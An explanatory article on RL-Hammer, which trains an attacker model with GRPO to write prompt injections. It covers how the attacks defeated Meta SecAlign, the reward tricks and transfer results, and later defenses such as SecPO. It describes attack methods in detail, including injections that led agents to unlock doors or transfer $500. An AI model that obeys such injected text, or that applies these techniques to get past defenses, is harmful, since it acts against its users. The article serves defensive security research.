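# RL-Hammer: prompt injection attacks learned by reinforcement learning, and what they showed about two defenses

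## Prompt injection and how defenses against it are tested

RL-Hammer is a method for training one language model to write prompt injection attacks against another. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, used it to attack two defenses that had looked strong in earlier tests, and both failed. The significance of this result depends on what the earlier tests measured.

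### The attack and the attacker

A language model works as an agent when it uses tools, such as email or a browser, to carry out a user's task. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in data the agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instruction instead of treating the text as data. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page that compares five tents, and the maker of one tent has planted a line in the page asking AI systems to call that tent the best. The agent does its job if it ignores the line or mentions it as an oddity, but the injection succeeds if the agent follows the line and praises the tent.

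Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of words. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which later work usually cites for this attack, includes an injection hidden in the middle of a Wikipedia article. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

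Researchers often study prompt injection together with jailbreaking, a different attack in which the user is the attacker rather than the victim and tries to get something from the model that its developer has forbidden. A jailbreak has mostly succeeded once the model starts to comply, but an injection usually has to produce one particular tool call with the right details. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives this difference as a reason why methods built for jailbreaks have carried over poorly to prompt injection.

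A claim that a defense works needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could. The threat model for prompt injection is fairly narrow. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) define it for Meta SecAlign, a set of open-weight Llama models that researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley fine-tuned to ignore instructions found in data. The attacker can insert or change text in the untrusted data, and knows the user's request and the format in which the model receives it. The attacker cannot change the system message (the developer's standing instructions) or the user message, and cannot make the software label untrusted text as trusted. The attack succeeds if the agent does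 what the attacker wanted, even if it also finishes the user's task, as when a good summary ends by recommending the tent maker's tent.

### Attack success rate and utility

The usual measure of security is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the target model does what the attacker wanted. It means little without the number of attempts allowed per case. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes run several attacks on each case and count it as a success for the attacker if any of them works, which can only raise the ASR.

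Utility is how well the defended model performs ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it. A defense needs to preserve utility as well as keep the ASR low, because an agent that never acts would have an ASR of 0% but be useless. When Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign, the forerunner of Meta SecAlign, to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the ASR on one benchmark's fixed injections fell to 0%, but the share of the benchmark's ordinary tasks that the model completed also fell, from 59.8% to 6.2%.

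Low utility can also distort the ASR. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often followed the injection but failed to complete the attacker's task. A low ASR may therefore reflect a model's lack of capability rather than resistance to injection.

### Two benchmarks: InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Most of the results on RL-Hammer come from the InjecAgent benchmark. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Each user request has the agent fetch outside content with one tool, and each attacker instruction calls for a different tool. Thirty of the attacker instructions do direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door. The other 32 steal data, and these attacks count only if the agent retrieves the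 data and then sends it off. Each test starts when the agent receives the fetched content containing the injection, and the result depends on what the agent does next.

Wen and colleagues describe this as a kind of worst case, since the agent has only two tools, the user's and the attacker's, and need not find the harmful one among dozens of others. The injections themselves are blunt requests, though, so their wording is not a worst case. Wen and colleagues used 510 cases, exactly the number that involve direct harm (17 × 30), which suggests that they left out the data theft cases. They kept 100 of the 510 for their final test, so one percentage point in their InjecAgent results is one case.

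AgentDojo is closer to real use. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated four settings (an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and gave the agent all the tools in each setting, between 11 and 28. The first version had 97 user tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls each, and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. A program decides whether an attack has succeeded by inspecting the simulated world afterwards, for example by checking whether money has left the account. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because a good injection might fool it too.

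ASRs on AgentDojo are easy to misread because their ceiling is well below 100%. Wen and colleagues measured this ceiling by giving the agent the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user. OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 63% of them, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 40%. The agents failed at the rest even though there was no injection to resist.

### Static and adaptive attacks

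A static attack is an injection written in advance and not adapted to the defense being tested. InjecAgent's "enhanced" setting is a typical example. It puts the same sentence, which tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions, before every attacker instruction. With one such injection per case, this raised the ASR against GPT-4 from 24% to 47%. It lowered the ASR against Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because such a crude sentence made the attack easier for the model to detect. Zhan and colleagues conceded that developers could filter the sentence out.

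In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses feedback from a particular defense to tailor the attack to it. In one InjecAgent case, the user wants to open a recipe for scones, and the page contains a request to transfer $500. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters ignored the benchmark's fixed injection and went on with the recipe. After RL-Hammer had trained against that model, it reworded the same request in a brisk, procedural style, and the model made the transfer. A tester who used only the fixed injection would have marked the model as safe on this case.

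Attacks can succeed far more often when they adapt to a defense than when they are static. One example is prompt sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports ASRs as low as 1% for defenses of this type against the static attacks in AgentDojo, but above 95% against an automated search that kept revising its injections, with many attempts per case. Other comparisons found smaller gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defenses that did best against static attacks failed in up to 50.0% of cases once the attacker could revise. Adaptive attacks are also not always strong. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a rise from 2.6% to only 6.4% for a defense named DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, and its adapted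 attack did worse than the fixed one against some weak defenses.

The best-known automated attack before RL-Hammer was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, devised for jailbreaks. GCG looks for a suffix, a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to append to a prompt. The attacker first picks a target text *y*\*, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and then tries to make that text as probable as possible by minimizing the loss

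L(*x*) = −log *p*(*y*\* | *x*),

where *x* is the whole input including the suffix. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot slide smoothly towards a better suffix. GCG instead uses the gradient of the loss to estimate, for each position in the suffix, which replacement tokens look most promising. It draws a batch of single-token swaps from that shortlist, computes the true loss for each, keeps the best and starts again. To use GCG for prompt injection, the attacker chooses as *y*\* the answer that the injected instruction asks for.

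GCG requires many queries and access to the target's internal weights. Nasr and colleagues cite 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, for a 20-token suffix. Wen and colleagues, who used GCG as a point of comparison, could run it directly only on open-weight models. For closed models, they had to rely on transfer, in which an attack trained against one model also works on another.

Researchers disagree on whether GCG is a fair test. Chen and colleagues call it a strong adaptive attack, while Nasr and colleagues complain that defenders run generic algorithms like GCG without adapting them to the defense. Both descriptions seem partly right, since GCG uses feedback from the defended model, but nobody has fitted its search to that model's particular defense.

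### What a failed attack shows

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, state the asymmetry on which the whole subject turns. To show that a defense can fail, an attacker needs one way past it. To show that it is robust, a defender would have to rule out every way. In terms of ASR, let *A* be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. For any single attack *a* in *A*,

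ASR(*a*) ≤ max ASR(*a*′), taken over all *a*′ in *A*.

A claim of robustness concerns the maximum ASR over all permitted attacks (the right side), but a test measures only the ASR of the attack used (the left side). If a defender claims an ASR of at most 2% and one permitted attack reaches 90%, the claim is false, regardless of the results of other attacks. If the tested attack reaches 0%, the maximum could still be any value. Only attacks within the threat model can refute the claim, which excludes attacks that rewrite the system message.

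*RAISED* (2026) gives an example of the second situation. It tested its own defense with an attack that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defense, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and could not improve. The paper concludes that the failed run is not evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks, and limits its claims to static ones.

Failed attacks can be evidence that a defense works, but how much they count depends on how strong the attacks were. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender can justify belief in a defense only by trying hard to break it and failing. Ordinary sampling is a weak test. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searches for one deliberately.

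Similar problems had arisen earlier with defenses for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses against such images from a single 2018 conference. Seven seemed strong because they disrupted the gradient that attacks follow, an effect the researchers call obfuscated gradients. The adversarial examples still existed but were harder to find. By approximating or rebuilding the gradient, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. One of the other two, which trained the classifier on attacks optimized against it during training, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and its authors' claims held up.

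Defenders responded by testing against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented all thirteen of the newer defenses they tested. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that a person has to tailor each one. RL-Hammer gives some reason to doubt that conclusion, since a training process tailors its attacks.

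Defenses are harder to test for language models than for image classifiers. Algorithms that needed little computation were far better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues observe that automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, and that skilled people routinely outdo them. When an automated attack on a language model fails, a very plausible explanation is that the attack was too weak. Even so, testing habits have been slow to change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) still describes adaptive testing of defenses for web agents as limited in scope.

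### The question behind RL-Hammer

By 2025, the developers of Meta SecAlign had reported an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 2% on several agent benchmarks. The instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to give system and user messages priority over tool outputs, had also held up well against static attacks. Wen and colleagues argued that such models seemed robust because earlier attacks had been too weak. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that learns only from the target's responses.

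Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein were at the University of Maryland, and the other five authors were at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where Wen did the work as an intern. Two of the five, Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, also co-wrote the Meta SecAlign paper, and a third, Kamalika Chaudhuri, co-wrote the original SecAlign paper. Some of the people who broke Meta SecAlign had therefore helped make it, and they had no obvious interest in making it look worse than it was. A later revision of the Meta SecAlign paper lists RL-Hammer among the attacks to which the model remains vulnerable.

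## How RL-Hammer trains its attacker

RL-Hammer's attacker starts as an ordinary open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Wen and colleagues gave it no warm-up data (successful attacks to imitate) before training began.

### The training loop

Each round starts from a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door. The attacker model rewrites the goal as several different injections. The training program places each injection in the output of a tool, where the target model reads it while working on the user's request. A program then checks whether the target calls the tool that the attacker wanted, with the right details. The injection gets a reward of 1 if the target does and 0 if it does not. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to make injections like the successful ones more likely.

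Unlike GCG, the loop can run directly on closed models. As in AgentDojo, no language model judges the result.

Wen and colleagues used 310 InjecAgent cases for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the final test. The attacker model receives only the goal, not the user's request or the surrounding page. If these are the direct-harm cases, each goal appears in 17 of them. Because 100 is not a multiple of 17, at least one goal must then appear both in the test set and among the other cases, and with a random split nearly all of them would. A high ASR on the test cases therefore shows that the learned wording works across user requests, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker can succeed with goals it wasn't trained on.

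*Learning to Inject* gives weak evidence that this matters. It trained RL-Hammer on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the target, and tested the trained attacker on eight cases from all four AgentDojo settings. The attacker succeeded on the two banking cases and failed on the other six.

### How GRPO scores the attempts

The learning method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. Older methods need either a second model that predicts rewards or a supply of paired examples, one better than the other. GRPO needs neither, because it compares each attempt with the others in its group. If the rewards in a group are *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the advantage of attempt *i* is

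*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / standard deviation(*r*).

GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose one attempt out of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.331. The success gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. (With the sample standard deviation, the values are +2.47 and −0.35.) Training therefore pushes toward the success seven times as strongly as it pushes away from each failure, which balances the seven failures against the one success.

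If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The attacker learns nothing from the group, even if some attempts came much closer than others. This is the problem of sparse reward. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group carries any signal. If each of *K* attempts succeeds with probability *s*, it is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ,

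where the two subtracted terms are the chances that all attempts fail and that all succeed. With eight attempts, a success probability of 25% makes about 90% of groups informative. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% are.

Wen and colleagues faced roughly these two cases. Before any training, their attacker model, given one attempt per test case, succeeded on 25% of cases against undefended Llama-3.1-8B but on at most 3% against each of the nine other models. Plain GRPO then raised the success rate against undefended Llama to about 60%, but the rate against defended models stayed near zero even after long training.

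### Three changes to the training

**Dropping the KL penalty.** Standard GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model π and the starting model π_ref:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)] over texts *y* written by π.

The penalty grows as the model comes to favor texts that the starting model would rarely have written. Its usual purpose is to preserve a model's general abilities, which an attacker does not need. Wen and colleagues found that even a fairly small penalty noticeably lowered the attacker's reward, whereas without it the reward became almost perfect. The injections remained readable English even without the penalty, probably because the attacker began as a model that writes fluently.

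**Training on an easy and a robust target together.** Wen and colleagues trained the attacker on an easy target and a robust one from the start. A robust target alone gives the attacker no reward to learn from. Training on an easy target first and then switching also failed. An attacker trained on a weaker Llama model still earned almost no reward when they continued its training on GPT-4o. Partway through training on an easy target, however, the attacker occasionally wrote injections that also worked on a robust one. With both targets present from the start, training could reinforce these injections when they appeared.

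The reward gives partial credit. An attempt earns 1 if it beats both targets, α if it beats only the robust one, 1 − α if it beats only the easy one, and 0 if it beats neither. With α = 0.5, the reward is simply the fraction of targets beaten. Suppose that, out of eight attempts, one beats both targets, three beat only the easy one and four beat neither:

| Result | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
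|---|---|---|---|
| Beats both targets | 1 | 1 | +1.98 |
| Beats only the easy target | 3 | 0.5 | +0.54 |
| Beats neither | 4 | 0 | −0.90 |

The mean reward is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is about 0.348. If the attacker were rewarded only for beating both targets, the three partial successes would have an advantage of −0.38, the same as the complete failures. With partial credit, training makes the partial successes more likely while still favoring the attempt that beat both targets. When no attempt beats the robust target, partial credit also lets the attacker learn from which attempts beat the easy one.

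In the ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time), an attacker trained only on the robust target had a reward close to zero throughout. When the attacker trained on both targets, its reward rose first on the easy one and then on the robust one. All-or-nothing rewards made learning much slower and produced a weaker attacker.

*Learning to Inject* handles sparse reward differently. Its AutoInject method keeps the KL penalty and has another language model judge whether each new attempt looks more promising than the best one so far, so the attacker gets a training signal even when both fail. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with up to 260 queries per case, removing this judgment lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5-nano from 36.57% to 25.00%. The paper also calls RL-Hammer's second target a strong assumption, because attackers rarely have access to the system they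 are attacking. This objection seems overstated, since the easy target is an open-weight model that attackers can run themselves.

The attacker must enclose its injection between two markers, and a successful attack earns a reward only if it follows this format. Without this rule, the attacker's texts became extremely long and repetitive and sometimes ended in gibberish, which slowed training and weakened the attacks.

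Wen and colleagues also tried a separate reward for correct format alone. Even when this reward was small, the attacker quickly learned to format its output and neglected the attack, so the ASR stayed low. The GRPO formula suggests why. When attacks almost never succeed, the rewards within a group usually differ only because of format. Suppose that all eight attacks fail but four are correctly formatted and earn a small reward *w*. The mean and the standard deviation are both *w*/2, so the formatted attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however small *w* is.

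### One pattern for every goal

A trained attacker tends to settle on a single pattern and apply it to every goal. One attacker wrote in a polite, deferential tone and another in a commanding, insistent one. In some cases the attacker left the goal unchanged and added the same kind of sentence before and after it. Training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions could produce different patterns.

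The training objective explains much of this. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) notes that attackers trained only to maximize reward collapse onto a single high-scoring output. If one pattern always works, using it every time already gets the maximum reward, so a second working pattern adds nothing. Under GRPO, the advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group succeeds, just as when every attempt fails, so the reward doesn't push the attacker to try other patterns.

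Wen and colleagues tried to make the attacks more varied by adding a reward for diversity. They measured similarity in several ways, including overlap in wording, closeness in meaning (computed from numerical representations of the text) and a language model's judgment of whether two attacks used the same strategy. Without a diversity reward, the language model classified the strategies as the same in 96% of comparisons. Each diversity reward greatly improved the measure it targeted, and the ASR stayed at 97% or more with one attempt per case. The ASR for unmodified goals matches that of undefended Llama, the easiest model to attack, so that was probably the target.

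Wen and colleagues read the injections and found that much of the variety was superficial. The attacker changed letter case and swapped words when it was rewarded for different wording, and it opened with irrelevant questions but made the same request when it was rewarded for different meaning. These questions also misled the judge, which found the same strategy in only 1% of comparisons.

This makes such an attacker less useful for finding weaknesses. One working pattern can refute a claim of robustness, but a hundred successful injections may all exploit the same weakness, and a developer who fixes it learns little about the others. A high diversity score does not rule this out, because the attacker may have raised the score without changing its strategy. Training several attackers from different starting conditions should reveal more weaknesses, though they may still miss some.

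Diversity rewards can still be useful. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that rewarding attacks for differing from a set of earlier ones slightly lowered success on familiar tasks but raised it on unfamiliar ones, although it sometimes made training collapse. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an attacker that is rewarded for varying its style and tactics and sees its earlier attempts when writing each new one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes another approach, in which the attacker trains against a varied group of models that are learning to resist it. Once these models learn to ignore a pattern, it stops working, and the attacker has to find others.

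### PISmith and the limits of the recipe

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, March 2026) explains more fully why GRPO fails against strong defenses. It attributes the failure to collapsing exploration. When successes are very rare, the attacker overfits to the few it finds. Its attempts become more alike, which makes new discoveries less likely, and it stops learning before it finds a strategy that works broadly. Even if the attempts stay varied, the many failures dilute what the attacker learns from a rare success.

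PISmith, their method, has a remedy for each problem. It adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the attacker's choices are. The bonus applies only when entropy falls too low, and it is larger when rewards are scarce. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful attempts, by more when successes are rarer. Like RL-Hammer, it drops the KL penalty, which can be written as

D(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref),

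where H(π) is the attacker's entropy and H(π, π_ref) measures how unlikely its texts are under the starting model. Removing the whole penalty frees the attacker from its starting point but also removes an incentive for variety. PISmith restores only that incentive.

The table shows Yin and colleagues' comparison. Each cell gives the ASR with one attempt per case, then the ASR with ten attempts, counting a case as a success if at least one attempt works.

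| Test | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B, average of 13 benchmarks | 5% / 13% | 48% / 70% | 87% / 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B, hardest of the 13 | 0% / 0% | 1% / 4% | 61% / 99% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B, InjecAgent | 6% / 11% | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, InjecAgent | 46% / 60% | 94% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| GPT-5-nano, InjecAgent | 11% / 24% | 86% / 96% | 95% / 100% |

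The two methods differ widely on the 13 benchmarks, which involve answering questions, working with retrieved documents and handling long texts rather than using tools. On InjecAgent they are nearly tied except against GPT-5-nano, so success there is a poor guide to how an attacker will do on other kinds of task. Plain GRPO also did better against GPT-4o-mini than the near-zero results of Wen and colleagues would suggest, even though OpenAI had trained that model with the instruction hierarchy. Reward is evidently sparser against some defended models than others, and some allow an attacker enough early successes to learn from.

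The comparison tests RL-Hammer's training method rather than the original attackers. PISmith's developers retrained RL-Hammer with their own 4-billion-parameter attacker model, their own instructions and, for the 13 benchmarks, only 100 training examples. RL-Hammer might have done better with settings chosen for it. But PISmith's ablation supports its diagnosis. With one attempt per case, PISmith's average ASR on the 13 benchmarks fell from 87% to 9% without the entropy bonus and to 57% without the extra weight on successes.

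Neither method helps if the attacker never succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* trained attackers with both methods against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and both had an ASR of 0% even with ten attempts per case. RL-Hammer also had an easy target to learn from, but that is useful only if some of the attacks that beat the easy target also beat the robust one, and none of them did. Training on a sequence of targets did succeed when the steps in difficulty were small enough. An attacker trained first on GPT-5-nano and then on GPT-5.6-Luna reached 87.5% against Luna with ten attempts, compared with 1.4% for one that started on the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

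## The first case: Meta SecAlign

Meta SecAlign changes the language model itself rather than adding a separate filter. RL-Hammer defeated both versions its developers released, Meta-SecAlign-8B and Meta-SecAlign-70B, which are built on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### How the defense works

Chat software gives each message a role, such as "system" or "user". Meta SecAlign adds an "input" role for untrusted data, such as web pages and emails. The new role has no effect until the model learns what it means, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to carry out the user's request and ignore any instruction in an input message.

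The training examples come from a general collection of instructions and involve no agents or tools. In one example, the user asks for a recipe and the input names a dish, an omelette. The training program inserts an unrelated question about the origins of yoga into the input, then pairs two responses written by the undefended model. The desirable response *y*⁺ answers the recipe request from the input without the injection, and the undesirable response *y*⁻ answers the yoga question.

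Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the model to prefer *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ when it sees the injected input *x*. It minimizes the loss

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π_θ(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ),

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the undefended model it started from, and σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵐ). The constant β sets how closely training ties the model to its starting point. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss falls as *y*⁺ becomes more likely than it was at the start and *y*⁻ becomes less likely.

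Chen and colleagues made two choices that preserved utility. The original SecAlign always put the simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model sometimes returned nothing. They therefore put about half of the injections at the beginning. The 70B model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks when trained with injections only at the end, and 84.5% when the position varied. They also had the undefended model write the training responses. Using responses from GPT-5 instead raised the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 0.5% to 28.5%.

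The finished 70B model resisted static attacks very well. Its ASR was 0.5% on InjecAgent, down from 53.8% for the undefended model, and 1.9% on AgentDojo, down from 14.7%, with one fixed injection per case. Across eight utility benchmarks, the largest loss was 2.7 percentage points. Utility on AgentDojo rose from 59.8% to 84.5% because the defended model less often got stuck in loops or failed to produce a usable tool call, though Chen and colleagues could not establish why these failures became rarer.

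### RL-Hammer's results

Wen and colleagues tested both versions on their 100 InjecAgent cases, with one attempt per case. The table gives the ASR for the main attacks. Every RL-Hammer attacker also trained on undefended Llama-3.1-8B as its easy target.

| Attack | Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent's default injections | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent's enhanced injections | 3% | 1% |
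| GCG | 21% | 5% |
| RL-Hammer trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98% | 99% |
| RL-Hammer trained on GPT-4o | 14% | 70% |
| RL-Hammer trained on GPT-5 | 40% | 63% |
| RL-Hammer trained on Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 45% |
| RL-Hammer trained on undefended Llama only | 43% | 2% |
| RL-Hammer trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 1% |

The attacker that reached 99% against the 70B model was trained on the 8B model, and its attacks transferred. It reached only 11% against GPT-4o and 0% against GPT-5. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to weaknesses that models in the same family share. Someone could therefore train an attacker on the small public model and use it against the large one without querying the large one first.

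When transferred to the 70B model, the other attackers had success rates ranging from 1% to 70%. Neither the 8B nor the 70B model was consistently harder to attack. The attacker trained on GPT-4o did far better against the 70B model, while the one trained only on undefended Llama did better against the 8B model. A tester who used only the attacker trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have concluded that the 70B model was nearly immune.

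The 98% against the 8B model also held up when Yin and colleagues retrained RL-Hammer for their comparison with PISmith.

### A search attack and its lessons

Nasr and colleagues reported a similar failure, also in October 2025, in a paper later published at USENIX Security. They attacked Meta SecAlign with a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising injections and a genetic algorithm selects which to keep. This raised the ASR on AgentDojo from 2% to 96%. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) later reran the attack in *SecPO*, a paper on a stronger defense, using what they describe as the original settings of up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases.

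Meta SecAlign was one of 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke or substantially weakened. The others included special prompts, separate detectors and checks that depend on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. The ASR exceeded 90% for most of them, and even the most resistant detector let through 71% of attacks. Against MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls, the search reached an ASR of 76% without information about the defense's design and 95% with it.

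They draw four lessons for testing:

- A low ASR on a small, fixed set of attacks can mislead. Defenses with nearly perfect scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.
- Automated attacks are useful, but surviving them does not prove robustness.
- People are still worth including. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a contest with over 500 entrants together succeeded in all of them.
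- Language models that judge whether an attack worked can be fooled, so researchers should check the successes by hand.

The comparison between people and search is not quite even, because hundreds of people can try many more ideas than one program. It still shows that the search missed attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ask developers to make it easy for others to test their defenses by attacking them. Meta SecAlign's developers did this by publishing the weights and code, which partly explains why there is so much evidence of its weaknesses.

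### Why AutoInject's figure is lower

*Learning to Inject*, which appeared in February 2026 and was later presented at the ICML conference, reports a much lower figure. Its AutoInject attack reached an ASR of 21.88% against the 70B model, with up to 260 attempts per case. The best fixed injection reached 3.12%. These three results for the defense differ in almost every respect:

| Attack | Test cases | Feedback from the model under test | Attempts per case | ASR |
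|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 100 from InjecAgent | None (trained on the 8B model) | 1 | 99% |
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | 80 from AgentDojo | Its full output | Up to 800 | 96% |
| AutoInject | Hardest AgentDojo tasks | Whether the attack and the user's task succeeded | Up to 260 | 21.88% |

The difference in benchmarks probably explains much of the gap, since an attack has to work within a longer task on AgentDojo than on InjecAgent. *Learning to Inject* also chose particularly hard cases. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 32 cases, of which AutoInject would have succeeded on seven. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 11% to 39%.

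Results also depend on an attack's access to the target and its number of attempts. AutoInject does not see what the target wrote. *Learning to Inject* also tested its own version of the search attack with the same access and budget as AutoInject. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo's banking tasks, this search reached 13.9% and AutoInject 36.57%. The original search's 96% is therefore probably due in large part to its larger budget and richer feedback.

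RL-Hammer makes one attempt per test case, but its attacker had already made many attempts on the 8B model during training. The number of attempts in a test does not include those training attempts, so RL-Hammer's 99% and AutoInject's 21.88% do not show which method is better.

The developers concede in their revised paper (2026) that strong adaptive attacks still beat the model, and their own tests support this. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, the 70B model's ASR was 0.5% when Chen and colleagues tried six fixed techniques per case, but 47.1% under GCG. Wen and colleagues had measured only 5% for GCG on InjecAgent, so the same algorithm can give very different results against the same model.

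### Why the defense failed

Nasr and colleagues' general explanation is that training on fixed or weak attacks does not protect a model against stronger ones. Image classifiers had gained some robustness from adversarial training, in which attacks were optimized against the model as it learned. Meta SecAlign was instead trained on simulated injections that were fixed before training began.

The SecPO paper, whose lead author also led the work on Meta SecAlign, accepts this explanation and adds another. Under certain assumptions, DPO is equivalent to maximizing a reward for secure responses minus a KL penalty like the one that RL-Hammer drops,

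β · KL( π_θ(· | *x*) ‖ π_ref(· | *x*) ),

which keeps the model close to its undefended starting point to preserve utility. But *x* contains an injection, and the undefended model tends to follow injections, so the penalty pulls the defended model back toward the behavior that training is supposed to remove.

An ideal defended model would treat an injected input exactly as the undefended model treats the same input without the injection. No such model exists, but its responses during training are easy to predict. The training program made *x* by adding an injection to a clean input *x*₀, so it can simply give *x*₀ to the undefended model. SecPO makes this one substitution in the DPO loss:

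L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*₀)] − β log [π_θ(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*₀)] ).

Let *G* be the log-probability of *y*⁺ minus that of *y*⁻. As a made-up example, suppose the undefended model has *G* = −30 on the injected input, so it strongly favors the response the attacker wants, and *G* = 50 on the clean one. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (*G* + 30) for DPO and 0.1 × (*G* − 50) for SecPO. Once training has raised the defended model's *G* to 20, these equal 5 and −3. An example's influence on the next update is proportional to σ of the negative of this value, which is 0.7% for DPO and 95% for SecPO, so SecPO keeps training on this example after DPO has nearly stopped. SecPO thus concentrates training on the examples where the injection most changed the undefended model's preference.

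Chen and colleagues combined the new loss with adversarial training of Llama-3.1-8B. For each training example, one language model proposed injections, the current version of the defended model responded, and another language model scored how well each injection worked. After 240 attempts, the defended model trained on the strongest injection found. Chen and colleagues then reused these injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Because the injections had been optimized against the Llama model, Qwen's training was not adversarial training in the strict sense.

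They tested the models on 1,024 cases from SEP, a benchmark that checks whether a model carries out an unrelated instruction in its data. The table separates the effect of stronger training attacks from that of the new loss. Each cell gives the ASR under the genetic search with 800 attempts per case, followed by the ASR under PISmith with ten.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
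| DPO, fixed injections (Meta SecAlign's method) | 89.1% / 95.1% | 93.7% / 94.0% |
| DPO, optimized injections | 29.2% / 23.5% | 60.9% / 6.5% |
| SecPO loss, optimized injections | 12.3% / 7.0% | 13.3% / 1.8% |

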